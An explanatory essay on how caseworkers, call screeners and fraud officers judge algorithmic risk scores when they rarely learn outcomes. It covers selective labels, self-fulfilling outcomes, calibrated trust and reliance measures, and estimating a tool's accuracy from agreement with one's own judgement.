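# How frontline users judge algorithmic risk scores when they never learn whether the scores were right

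## Risk scores and the outcomes their users never see

Public agencies usually receive more reports, claims and files than their staff can look into, and many now use statistical tools to help decide which ones to pursue. These tools use records to compute a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely a particular event is, such as a child's removal from home or a missed court date. The frontline user is the caseworker, call screener, police officer or investigator who sees the score and decides what to do about the case. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools in pretrial decisions, and they list child welfare, benefit fraud and services for homeless people among the other uses.

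Most frontline users of risk scores rarely find out whether a score was right, because they make their decision and the case moves on. Information received after a decision about whether the tool's output was correct is called outcome feedback. Without it, users have no direct way to judge a tool's technical performance, which is how accurately it forecasts the event in question, both overall and for particular kinds of case. Someone who reads a daily weather forecast, by contrast, soon learns whether it rained, and after a year has a fair idea of how far to trust the forecaster.

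### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Few public-sector tools have drawn as much research as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the child welfare agency of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, an April 2024 review by the county's Department of Human Services, describes how it works. Someone, perhaps a teacher, calls the county's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A call screener writes down the allegations, checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds any other relevant members of the household, and looks up the names in the county's data warehouse. The screener then runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. The county uses the tool for reports that state law allows it to dismiss without an investigation.

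The score estimates how probable it is that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. That event is the tool's predicted outcome: the recorded event that its developers built it to forecast, which may differ from the harm the user cares about. The developers worked from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014 and some 800 items of administrative data. Their first version also forecast whether someone would report the family again. The county later dropped re-referral, because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. (One can imagine a family with a hostile neighbour and a telephone.)

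Screeners do not always see the number. When the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead, and the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. When the score is 12 or lower and the household has no child under seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to dismiss. Supervisors can change either default and, according to the county, regularly do. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with 12 of the county's screeners and supervisors, describes how the report, the score and the screener's recommendation go to a supervisor, who makes the final decision or asks the screener to find out more first.

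If the supervisor decides to investigate ("screens in" the referral), the case passes to an investigator who never sees the score. Nor does any caseworker who deals with the family afterwards. The county welcomes this because the score then cannot affect the finding on maltreatment or the decision to remove a child, and it is a sensible guard against self-fulfilling forecasts. But it also means that the people who learn what was happening in the household cannot compare it with the forecast, because only those who handed the case on know what the tool predicted. If the supervisor screens the referral out, the agency records it and takes no further action. The procedure as the county describes it includes no step for reporting results back to the screener. A screener may learn something if a new call comes in about the same family, since the review includes the family's history, but this follow-up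 is haphazard and covers only families who are reported more than once.

Other users see many more outcomes. A benefit-fraud officer, for example, might receive a batch of flagged files each Monday, interview the claimants, go through their bank statements and close each file as fraud or no fraud. The officer learns the result of every case they open, often within weeks, and might reasonably feel well informed about the tool, but they never see the files it didn't flag.

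### Cases that nobody investigates

Suppose the tool scores 1,000 referrals to the fraud office. The office investigates the 200 with the highest scores and confirms fraud in 60 of them, a hit rate of 30%. The office can't tell from that rate alone whether the scores helped, because it doesn't know how much fraud it would have found in the other 800.

The answer depends entirely on the other 800 referrals, which nobody has opened. The table shows three possibilities for them. In all three, the officer opens the same 200 files and finds the same 60 frauds.

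| Frauds among the 800 unopened files | Rate among the unopened files | Rate among all 1,000 | Share of all fraud that the 200 investigations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 7.6% | 79% |
| 240 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 400 | 50% | 46% | 13% |

If the unopened files contain 16 frauds, the tool is very useful, because fraud is about four times as common in the files it selects as in the whole pool. If they contain 240, the tool is worthless, because an officer who picked 200 files at random would also expect to find 60 frauds. If they contain 400, the tool is harmful, because a random selection of 200 files would have turned up about 92.

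Let *s* be the share of cases that the office investigates, *h* the hit rate among them and *m* the rate among the rest. The rate in the whole pool is then *b* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*m*. A natural measure of how well the tool picks cases is *h*/*b*, the factor by which it beats a random draw. The tool beats chance if *h* is larger than *m*, but the officer knows only *s* and *h*. Without *m*, the officer cannot make that comparison or calculate *b* and *h*/*b*.

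Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which an agency has recorded outcomes only for the cases where someone made a particular decision. Even after ten years and 2,000 opened files, the officer will know *h* very precisely but *m* no better than at the start, unless the office opens some low-scoring files at random.

In a hospital, by contrast, the outcome depends less on the tool's user. Doctors can diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening condition, whether or not the software has raised an alert. Outside evaluators of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, could therefore count its misses. Liu and colleagues report that it failed to identify 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Even with careful records, the fraud office cannot use its closed files to calculate the share of fraud cases its tool misses.

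In child welfare, the screened-out referrals correspond to the 800 unopened files. If a court later ordered the removal of a screened-out child, the county's records would show it, but generally only after a new report had led someone to investigate. Otherwise, the outcomes of dismissed reports tend to come to light when a child has been seriously harmed or has died. Focal News, in *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026), reported that dozens of Kentucky children died or nearly died after officials had screened out earlier reports about them. A screener who reads such a story learns of real failures but gets little help in estimating *m*, because officials had dismissed thousands of reports and the deaths do not show how many of the others concerned children in danger.

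### Decisions that change the outcome

Even when users learn the outcome, their own decisions may have changed it. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-scoring families would have lost a child to court-ordered removal without intervention, and that the help that follows an investigation keeps 15 of those 40 families together. The record then shows 25 removals, so a tool that correctly forecast 40% appears to have overstated the risk by more than half. This apparent error grows as the help becomes more effective.

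An investigation can also make removal more likely, because it puts a family in contact with people who can ask a judge for a removal order and may uncover conditions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Two families with identical home lives then have different chances of removal because the agency investigated only one of them. When a high-scoring case ends in removal, an observer cannot tell from the removal alone how far the score was accurate and how far the decision to investigate caused the removal. Keeping the score from investigators removes one way a prediction might fulfil itself, but the score can still affect the outcome through the screening decision.

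Pretrial detention is the extreme case. Judges use tools that estimate the chance that a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime, and they may then release the person, attach conditions, set bail or order detention. A detained defendant has no real opportunity to skip the hearing, so a judge who orders detention because of a high score can never learn that the score was mistaken.

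Liu and colleagues conclude that using a predictive tool amounts to a change of policy, and that agencies should evaluate it by its effects on decisions and people. Evaluations usually measure how well the model fits past data. They also point out that these effects are hard to isolate. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic assessment, but such tools tend to arrive together with other reforms, so the fall cannot simply be attributed to the tool. A single user who sees only one caseload is unlikely to do better at isolating a tool's effects than researchers with data for a whole state.

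Users can sometimes consult the developer's published accuracy figures instead, and a figure computed on the agency's own cases deserves some weight. But many agencies buy their tools from vendors, who may have measured accuracy on a different population and a somewhat different task. Liu and colleagues warn that such figures often fail to carry over. Allegheny County is better placed than most agencies because its tool was built from its own records.

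### Late results and disputed ones

The Allegheny forecast covers two years. The county's screening staff make more than 80 decisions a day, so even on a five-day week they will have made over 40,000 others before the period for today's first referral runs out. No screener could hold a particular score in mind for that long and set it against the result. And the result arrives elsewhere: an investigator writes up the findings, a caseworker follows the family, a judge rules on removal. Learning from these cases would require somebody to match old scores to later court records and bring them back to the person who took the call, by which time the county may well have revised the tool. (It had reached a third version by July 2019.)

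Even if somebody did all of this, it would still be unclear what the result was evidence of. A judge orders a removal based on what the agency presents, under the law and the habits of a particular court. If a child suffers serious harm that nobody reports, a low score for that child counts as correct in the data. A high score also counts as correct when a child is removed from a home where, in the screener's view, the family needed money and child care. So the screener might learn that the tool predicts removals very well and still have good reason to hesitate over it, because the screener taking the call has to judge whether the child is safe.

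Kawakami and colleagues contrast this kind of work with the reading of medical images, where researchers can at least compare a physician's answer with a consensus of experts. In child welfare, they argue, people may dispute the very labels that count as the truth, or the labels may be imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker is trying to predict. The point has numerical consequences. The county's review describes a Californian study of a model patterned on Allegheny's, in which researchers took the 7% of children with the highest scores and looked at what followed. Nearly 75% of them entered foster care. Only 33% had a substantiated allegation of abuse, and just under 30% had three or more further referrals. Which of these figures is the hit rate? A user who cares about placements and a user who cares about proven abuse could look at the same children and come away with very different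 opinions of the tool. (It did better than the county's comparison instrument, a checklist that workers fill in by hand, on all three counts, so the ranking of the two tools was less sensitive to the choice than the size of the number was.)

The fraud officer has a milder version of the problem. An overpayment may come from fraud or from a claimant's confusion about the form, and the officer's own finding decides which one is recorded. An appeal may reverse that finding a year later, and quite possibly no one will tell the officer.

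### What one-sided experience does to confidence

The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth argued in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) that experience can make people in this position confident rather than unsure. Many studies had found the judgement of experts and laypeople to be poor, sometimes no better than chance, yet people still had great confidence in it. Einhorn and Hogarth wanted to explain why experience had not corrected them.

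Their answer lies in the structure of the task. A person judges a case, acts on the judgement, and later uses the outcome to assess it. An employer sees how the people they hired perform, but never how the applicants they turned down would have performed. People are also bad at seeking out evidence that might prove them wrong, so they seldom notice that these outcomes are missing. They count their successes, but the number of successes depends on several things besides the quality of the judgement.

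The hit rate depends partly on how common the event is. If 70% of claims in a district contain some irregularity, an officer whose hunches are worthless will still remember about seventy successes after opening a hundred files. It also depends on how selective the office is. Suppose that 25 of the 60 frauds in the earlier example were in the 50 files with the highest scores. An office with only enough staff to open those 50 would see a hit rate of 50%, while its better-staffed neighbour, using the same tool on the same claimants, saw 30%. The action taken can also affect the outcome, as when an employer trains new recruits well and they then perform well. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined these factors with the true validity of the judgement, and found that people would gain and keep confidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

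That argument was about people's confidence in their own judgement, but it carries over to a tool fairly directly, because the arithmetic is the same whether a person or a tool selected the cases. An officer who opens only flagged files will credit the tool with every fraud in them, including those that a random draw would have turned up anyway.

Users of risk scores need not always overrate them. Einhorn and Hogarth's result depends on a steady supply of apparent successes, and many risk scores concern events that are rare even among high-scoring cases. In the first row of the table, the tool was excellent, yet the officer closed 140 of 200 files having found nothing and may well have concluded that it gives too many false alarms. Whether one-sided experience produces too much confidence or too little therefore depends on how often the predicted event is found in flagged cases, and that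 frequency is a poor measure of the tool's skill, whether it is high or low. Missing feedback should be expected to weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, but this does not settle whether a given user will come to trust the score too much or too little.

### When experience does teach

Many people do learn from experience, and some become extraordinarily good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to identify when this happens. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose snap decisions were often right, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment has to contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. Second, the person must have an adequate opportunity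 to learn those cues, which takes long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler link the two conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, arguing that experience can supply accurate feedback only where the task is predictable.

Neonatal nurses meet both conditions. Some can recognise an infection in an infant before the blood test comes back, and the result then shows them whether they were right. Forecasters of distant political events fail the first condition, since there may be little for anyone to learn. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" when their feedback misleads people. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the infection and would have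 made his hunches look accurate.

Allegheny screeners must judge both families and the tool, and experience might teach them one skill without the other. Some of their work allows quick correction. If they misunderstand what a caller saw, a second call will correct the mistake, and over the years they may become very good at getting a full account from a nervous teacher. Forecasting a court order two years away does not allow such quick correction. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for having real skill at some parts of a job and not at others, which they think is normal among professionals. In one of their examples, which is close to the fraud officer's work, auditors who are expert with hard data such as accounts receivable may do much less well with softer material such as signs of fraud.

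For judging the tool, the first condition might well hold. There may be valid cues that a score is likely to be wrong, such as outdated records or a household member missing from the data. The second condition fails. A screener who has run the tool thousands of times has had ample process feedback, which is what a user learns by watching a tool work without learning whether it was right. They know which sorts of family tend to get high scores and which scores seem odd, but they have not had a run of cases in which they found out whether an odd score was correct.

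Users also can't make up for the missing feedback by relying on their own confidence. Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy because it often reflects how consistent the available information is, rather than how good it is. Five weak facts that all support the same conclusion can feel like strong evidence. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, the training school sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as convinced that he understood each new candidate.

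Statistical methods have the advantage when cues are weak and noisy, because a formula uses such cues consistently and people do not, so none of this is a reason to ignore the tool. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which the mechanical method was more accurate in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. On that record, a screener who had to choose without knowing how accurate a particular tool was should probably choose the formula. But the researchers in those studies knew the outcomes, and the result is an average over many formulas, some of them no better than the clinician. Kahneman and Klein also list what a good algorithm requires, including a reliable and measurable criterion of success and reasonably stable conditions. Where the recorded outcome is an official's disputed decision, and where the agency's own actions alter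 it, the tool's developers face some of the same gaps in the evidence as its users.

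## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Users who seldom learn whether a score was right still have to decide how much to believe it. Researchers usually discuss this as calibration, which is how well a person's trust in a tool matches what the tool can do. Calibration is hard to judge, partly because "trust" sometimes refers to people's beliefs and sometimes to their behavior.

### Belief and behaviour

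Trust is a user's belief that a tool will perform well enough to rely on. Trustworthiness is how well the tool's performance justifies that belief. Reliance is how much the tool's output changes the user's decisions.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. For example, a fraud officer who has little trust in her office's tool may still follow its flag and investigate a claim that looks fine to her, because an override (a decision that departs from the score's recommendation) would take paperwork. A colleague might believe the tool is right nine times in ten and still refuse to stop anyone's benefits on the basis of a flag, since one family in ten would wrongly lose its rent money.

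Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, call the user's belief "perceived trustworthiness" and reserve "trust" for the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to the tool's mistakes. On their account, a person becomes willing once the perceived evidence in the tool's favour passes a threshold, which is lower for people with a trusting disposition. Whether the person then acts on that willingness depends on the stakes. The colleague who refuses to stop benefit payments trusts the tool but finds the possible harm too great.

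They also treat trustworthiness as relative to the user. Whether a tool is accurate enough depends on how well that person would do without it. A diagnostic system that is right in 85% of cases may be good enough for a novice who does worse alone, while an expert might want 95%.

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, is the standard source for the idea of calibrated trust. Lee and See wanted operators to rely on automated systems appropriately. Calibrated trust rises and falls with a tool's actual performance. Without it, users drift into over-reliance, following a tool when it is wrong, or under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See thought trust also depends on process, or whether the system's methods suit the situation, and purpose, or whether the system seems meant to serve the operator's interests. A fraud officer might accept that a tool finds fraud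 and still distrust it because she suspects that management uses it to monitor her.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy case by case

A user's trust can match a tool's overall accuracy without matching its accuracy on particular cases. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each handle 100 claims with a tool that gives a yes-or-no recommendation on each claim and is right 70% of the time. Anna always follows the recommendation. Ben follows it in 70 claims that he picks at random. Clara follows it in exactly the claims where it is right.

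| | Follows a correct recommendation | Follows a wrong one | Overrides a correct one | Overrides a wrong one | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Ben | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58 |
| Clara | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

Ben gets 58 decisions right, 49 by following good advice and 9 by overriding bad advice (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%). Asked how often the tool is right, all three might answer "about 70%". Ben and Clara also have the same adherence rate, which is the share of recommendations they follow, so that rate cannot show whose trust fits the individual case. Someone who overrode only correct recommendations could also follow 70 recommendations but would get just 40 decisions right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with an example in which the adherence rate and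 the tool's accuracy are both 66.7%, and the final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

If Ben can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, he would do better to copy Anna. Following a 70% tool 70% of the time may look like moderation, but each override is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. If a tool is right with probability *p* and a user follows a random share *a* of its recommendations, the expected accuracy is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*), which rises with *a* for any tool better than a coin toss. A training course that moved Ben's adherence from 70% to 90% would therefore raise his accuracy from 58% to 66% without teaching him which recommendations to doubt. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues warn against treating better decisions as proof that people have learned to tell correct advice from wrong.

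Researchers have not agreed on a correct adherence rate. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests for excessive reliance, including whether people accept advice more often than the system is accurate. Anna relies too much by that test and Ben does not, although Anna makes better decisions. A more useful test on the list is whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones, but applying it requires knowing which suggestions were wrong.

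Clara is an unfair standard because nobody could know in advance which 30 recommendations to reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. It defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the tool's recommendation when it differs from their own. It then splits any shortfall from the rational decision-maker's performance into the loss from following the tool too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

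Suppose an officer and the tool disagree on 100 claims. In 60 of them the records are up to date, and the tool is right in 54. In the other 40 the records are old, and the tool is right in only 16. Each claim is a yes-or-no question, so the officer is right whenever the tool is wrong. Her best policy is to follow the tool when the records are up to date and her own view when they are old. This gives 54 + 24 = 78 correct decisions, with a reliance level of 60%. If she always follows the tool, she gets 70 right, 8 fewer than under the best policy, because she relies on it too much. If she follows it on a random 60 claims, her reliance level is still the ideal 60%, but she gets only 54 right on average, 24 fewer than under the best policy, because she doesn't choose the right cases in which to follow it.

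The two losses need different remedies. Telling staff how accurate the tool is might correct the level, but it would not help them recognise the old files. Guo and colleagues measure both losses by their consequences rather than by distance from the ideal level, because when the tool's score and the user's own judgment are equally uninformed, it hardly matters which one the user follows.

All of this assumes that a recommendation is simply right or wrong, but a risk score is usually a probability. A family with a 30% risk of court-ordered removal may stay together without making the score wrong. Over many such families, about 30% should experience removal. Statisticians also call a score with this property "calibrated", but they are referring to the forecasts, not to users' trust, and a user may badly misjudge a tool whose forecasts are calibrated. It becomes meaningful to call the tool right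 or wrong in a single case once an agency turns the score into advice, as Allegheny County does with its default decisions for very high and very low scores.

### What each measure needs

The easiest measure to obtain is the agreement fraction, the share of a user's decisions that match the tool's recommendations. An agency can calculate it from its own logs. But a screener who would have chosen the same families as the tool without seeing its recommendations has an agreement fraction of 100%, even though the tool changed none of the decisions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the user's first decision matches the advice.

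The switch fraction avoids this problem because it is the share of initial disagreements with the tool in which the user switched to the tool's answer. Calculating it requires a decision recorded before the user sees the output, which ordinary casework often lacks. An Allegheny screener, for example, runs the tool before making a recommendation, so the files can't show what the screener would have recommended without it.

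When the advice is a number, researchers can calculate the weight a user gives to it:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If an officer puts the chance of fraud at 40%, sees a score of 80% and revises the estimate to 50%, the weight given to the score is 10/40, or 0.25. Calculating this weight requires estimates from before and after the officer sees the score, on the same scale as the score. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the score. The measure would be awkward to use with a score from 1 to 20, because few people form a first impression in those units.

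None of these measures depends on whether the tool was right, so none can show calibration by itself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that took this into account. Ten used relative AI reliance, which is how often users switched to the tool's answer when they were wrong at first and the tool was right. Nine used relative self-reliance, which is how often users kept their own answer when they were right and the tool was wrong. Suppose an officer switches in 18 of 30 cases of the first kind (60%) and keeps her answer in 15 of 20 of the second (75%). Someone who switched at random 60% of the time would keep their answer 40% of the time, so the two figures would add up to 100%. Hers add up to 135%, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

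Calculating those figures, however, requires knowing the right answer in all 50 cases, including the claims she decided not to investigate. This is easy in a laboratory but rarely possible in a fraud office. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked people to decide before seeing the advice, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so the best measures mostly describe people in settings quite unlike frontline work.

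*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people's stated trust in a tool corresponds to their behaviour, without telling participants after each case whether they had been right. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students was likely to graduate or drop out. A simulated tool gave them a prediction for each student and was wrong about four. About half the participants had to record an initial decision before seeing the tool's prediction.

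Afterwards everyone filled in a questionnaire about trust. Their answers correlated only weakly with the agreement fraction (0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement), and just as weakly with the switch fraction among those who had made a first decision. The researchers suggest that some people agreed often because their own hunches resembled the tool's predictions, whatever they thought of the tool.

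Participants agreed with the tool 73% of the time, which happens to be its accuracy, and 73% of their final decisions were correct. Someone who agreed at random at that rate would have been right about 61% of the time. Together, these averages imply that participants followed roughly 82% of the correct predictions and half of the wrong ones. They could tell correct predictions from wrong ones to some degree, but they were no more accurate than someone who always agreed with the tool. An agency that knew only the 73% agreement rate could not have worked this out.

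Measuring reliance can also change it. In one experiment, participants who recorded a decision before seeing the prediction accepted wrong advice more often than those who saw the prediction immediately. An earlier experiment found the opposite, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task. Either way, a switch fraction measured in a special trial may not describe how staff use the predictions on their normal screens.

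Self-reported trust measures calibration only when researchers compare it with the system's performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to rate a system's predictions about skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 100: their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. The gap between ratings and performance did not shrink with experience.

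It was also unclear what the ratings measured. The correlations among the three were between 0.87 and 0.93, so people hardly distinguished concepts that theorists treat as separate. The distance between the ratings and the system's performance also depended on whether the researchers measured performance by accuracy, precision (the share of lesions flagged as cancer that were cancer) or recall (the share of cancers that the system flagged). If a fraud tool's flags are usually right but it misses most fraud, a trust rating of 70 may be too low compared with its precision and too high compared with its recall.

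### How people assess a tool they cannot check

Users can't observe a tool's trustworthiness directly, so they have to infer it. Schlicker and colleagues describe this inference in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which adapts psychological theories of how people judge each other's personalities. In the model, information passes from the tool to the user through cues, and the user's judgement is accurate only if this process works at four points.

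Suppose a fraud tool performs badly on claimants who have recently moved, because its address records are out of date. The date of the last address update is then a relevant cue, meaning that it is related to how well the tool performs. The cue must also be available, because if the software hides the date, even a careful officer cannot use it. She then has to detect it, which she may fail to do with forty files waiting and the date in small grey type. Finally, she has to use it correctly. An old date is a reason to put less weight on the score, whether high or low, and she would misuse the cue if she took it as a sign that the claimant was hiding something.

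Schlicker and colleagues cite several findings about this last step. Lay people tend to give more weight to a few personal experiences with a system than to large-scale test results, and early errors seem to lower their opinion of a system more than later ones. People also use cues that have little or no connection with performance. For example, a human-like manner can raise people's trust, even though a designer could give one to any system, competent or not.

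Without outcome feedback, users lose what would normally be the most relevant cue, the tool's record on their own cases. They then fall back on proxy signals, observable features that they treat as signs of accuracy. The model can be used to check whether any such signal is related to performance, and whether users can access it, notice it, and interpret it correctly. It is presented as a conceptual framework whose parts all still need empirical testing, so it is better for locating a possible failure than for predicting how often one will occur.

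One person's assessment then becomes a cue for others. A developer tests the tool and publishes an accuracy figure, a director reads it and praises the tool at a staff meeting, and an officer who has never seen the test repeats the praise to a new colleague. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. They save a lot of work, since few officers could audit a statistical model, but people share their conclusions more readily than the standards behind them. The director may have asked only whether the tool would save money, while the new colleague assumes that someone checked whether it wrongly flags people.

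The model also distinguishes accurate assessments from justified ones. An officer may find every available cue, interpret each sensibly, and still overrate a tool because nobody has published its failures on a certain type of claim. Her assessment is then justified but inaccurate, and it would be unfair to blame her for poor calibration when the remedy is to provide better cues.

### Warranted trust and lucky trust

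Two officers believe that a tool is right about 70% of the time, and it is. One bases this belief on an audit of the office's past cases. The other bases it on the clean layout of the screen and would have believed the same of a tool that was right half the time. A measure that compares belief with performance gives both officers a perfect score.

Many researchers would say that only the officer who read the audit has the right kind of trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) takes from work by Alon Jacovi and colleagues the idea that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. On this account, trust that merely coincides with good performance is a matter of luck. Researchers usually tell the two apart by changing how trustworthy the tool is and seeing whether reliance changes with it.

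If both officers make the same decision on a single claim, the cause of their trust doesn't matter. It matters over time because agencies revise their tools, records go out of date and the population of claimants changes. If accuracy fell to 55%, a new audit would lower the trust of the officer who reads audits, but her colleague would keep trusting the tool because of its layout. Warranted trust is valuable mainly because it can change when the tool's accuracy does. An agency that measures trust only once, when the tool is working well, won't learn whether its staff's trust is warranted.

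Users' trust can be warranted even if they don't examine the evidence themselves. If a director endorses tools only after good audits and withdraws them after bad ones, an officer who simply believes the director has warranted trust, because the tools' performance indirectly causes it. If the director would endorse any tool the agency had paid for, the same belief could be right only by luck. The officer may be unable to tell which kind of director she has, so her trust may be warranted without her being able to know it.

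In the experiment with skin lesions, average trust was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the accuracy that participants had encountered. Ventura and colleagues caution that this match may be due to chance rather than calibration. They also assigned each participant to one of five sets of cases on which the system performed differently. The set explained about 6% of the variation in trust ratings and, on average, about 31% of the variation in the distance between ratings and performance. The researchers infer that participants noticed the differences in quality. The 6% figure gives some support to that inference, but the 31% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Because performance differed between sets, the distance would differ too, even if everyone gave every prediction the same rating.

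### When the predicted outcome is a poor stand-in

So far "performance" has meant accuracy at forecasting the predicted outcome. Where that outcome differs from the harm the user cares about, a user's trust may be well calibrated to one but not the other. For example, a tool's yes-or-no forecasts of court-ordered removal might be right in 85% of cases, while removal matches real danger to the child in 80%. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the forecast agrees with real danger in 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71% of cases. (Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 65% to 95%.) A screener who trusts the tool about 70% would then look 15 points too sceptical if researchers scored her against removals, but almost perfectly calibrated if they scored her against danger.

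Schlicker and colleagues define trustworthiness relative to the user's own standards, so a screener's trust should match how well the tool serves her purposes. This explains why reasonable screeners can differ about the same tool. Without limits, though, the definition makes calibration too easy, because a person can increase a system's trustworthiness by lowering her standards. A screener is also a public official, so her purposes are not entirely her own. Her official task, judging whether a child is safe, seems a better reference point than her private standards or the predicted outcome.

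Benk and Sokol doubt that calibration makes sense in such cases, because it requires a fixed goal and someone who can tell which outputs are correct. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks a tool which of two paths is shorter. The tool answers correctly and the hiker takes the shorter path, but it has no shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance but had asked it the wrong question. They add that a tool may change its user's goals, which changes the standard for judging it. A screener who works with removal forecasts for years might come to think of danger as whatever leads to removal. Her trust would then look better calibrated even though the tool had not improved.

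Benk and Sokol direct the same criticism at Guo and colleagues, whose calculation of losses requires a known payoff for every decision. An agency using it would have to say how many needless investigations are as bad as one missed case of abuse. The objection is fair, but a screener must make some such trade-off, even if only implicitly, whenever she decides on a referral. Benk and Sokol would judge decisions by how people frame the problem and choose a strategy, though they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

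It seems more practical to separate a screener's belief about how well the tool forecasts removals from her judgement of how much a likely removal reveals about danger. Researchers can partly measure the tool's forecasting, so they can check her belief about it. If they see only that she often overrides the tool, they cannot tell whether she has misjudged its forecasts or is looking for a different kind of harm.

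## Agreement with one's own judgement as evidence of accuracy

A user who cannot compare a tool's forecasts with outcomes can still compare them with her own opinion. A call screener reads a report, thinks the family is in serious trouble, and sees a high score of 19. On the next report she expects a low score and gets one. After a few hundred referrals she has a rough idea of how often the score matches her own view, which may be the only track record she ever has for the tool.

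A frontline user who never learns whether the risk scores were right may well conclude that the tool is accurate if its scores usually match her own judgement. She is assuming that she is usually right and that her mistakes and the tool's are independent, so the tool is no more likely to be wrong on a case she has misjudged than on any other. If both assumptions are true, a tool that often agrees with her must usually be right too, because two judges who err independently will seldom keep reaching the same answer unless it is correct.

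### What the rate of agreement reveals

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an investigation would confirm fraud. Let *a* be the probability that the officer is right and *b* the probability that the tool is right. With only two possible answers, an officer and a tool that are both wrong have given the same answer, so they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

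agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

and solving for the tool's accuracy gives

*b* = (agreement + *a* − 1) / (2*a* − 1)

Suppose the officer is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 56% of files and both are wrong in 6%, so they agree in 62%. An officer who knows her own accuracy and how often she agrees with the tool can calculate the tool's accuracy without seeing any outcomes: (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.70.

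Few officers will do this algebra. An officer who treats the agreement rate as the tool's accuracy will put it at 62%, which is too low because she has counted disagreements against the tool even when she was wrong. Even a perfect tool would score only 80% by this count, since it would disagree with her on every file she got wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that someone who only counts agreements can therefore never discover that an adviser is better than she is. She would still rank several tools in the right order if she is right more than half the time, because agreement then rises with *b*.

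An officer's rate of agreement with a tool rises by 2*a* − 1 points for every point of the tool's accuracy, where *a* is the share of cases the officer judges correctly. If she is right 80% of the time, a tool that is ten points more accurate produces six more points of agreement. If she is right 60% of the time, it produces only two, and if she is right half the time it produces none, because she will agree with any tool in about 50% of files. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants failed to learn without feedback which AI adviser was reliable. On most of the questions they were in the position of the officer who is right half the time, as they were confidently right about half of these questions and confidently wrong about the other half.

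Chance adds more uncertainty to a less accurate officer's estimate of a tool's accuracy. Over 100 files, it will typically shift the rate at which the officer and the tool agree by about five percentage points. If the tool is right 70% of the time, that leaves an officer who is right 80% of the time uncertain about the tool's accuracy by about eight points, and an officer who is right 60% of the time uncertain by about 25. The second officer would need roughly 950 files to estimate the tool's accuracy as precisely as the first could from 100.

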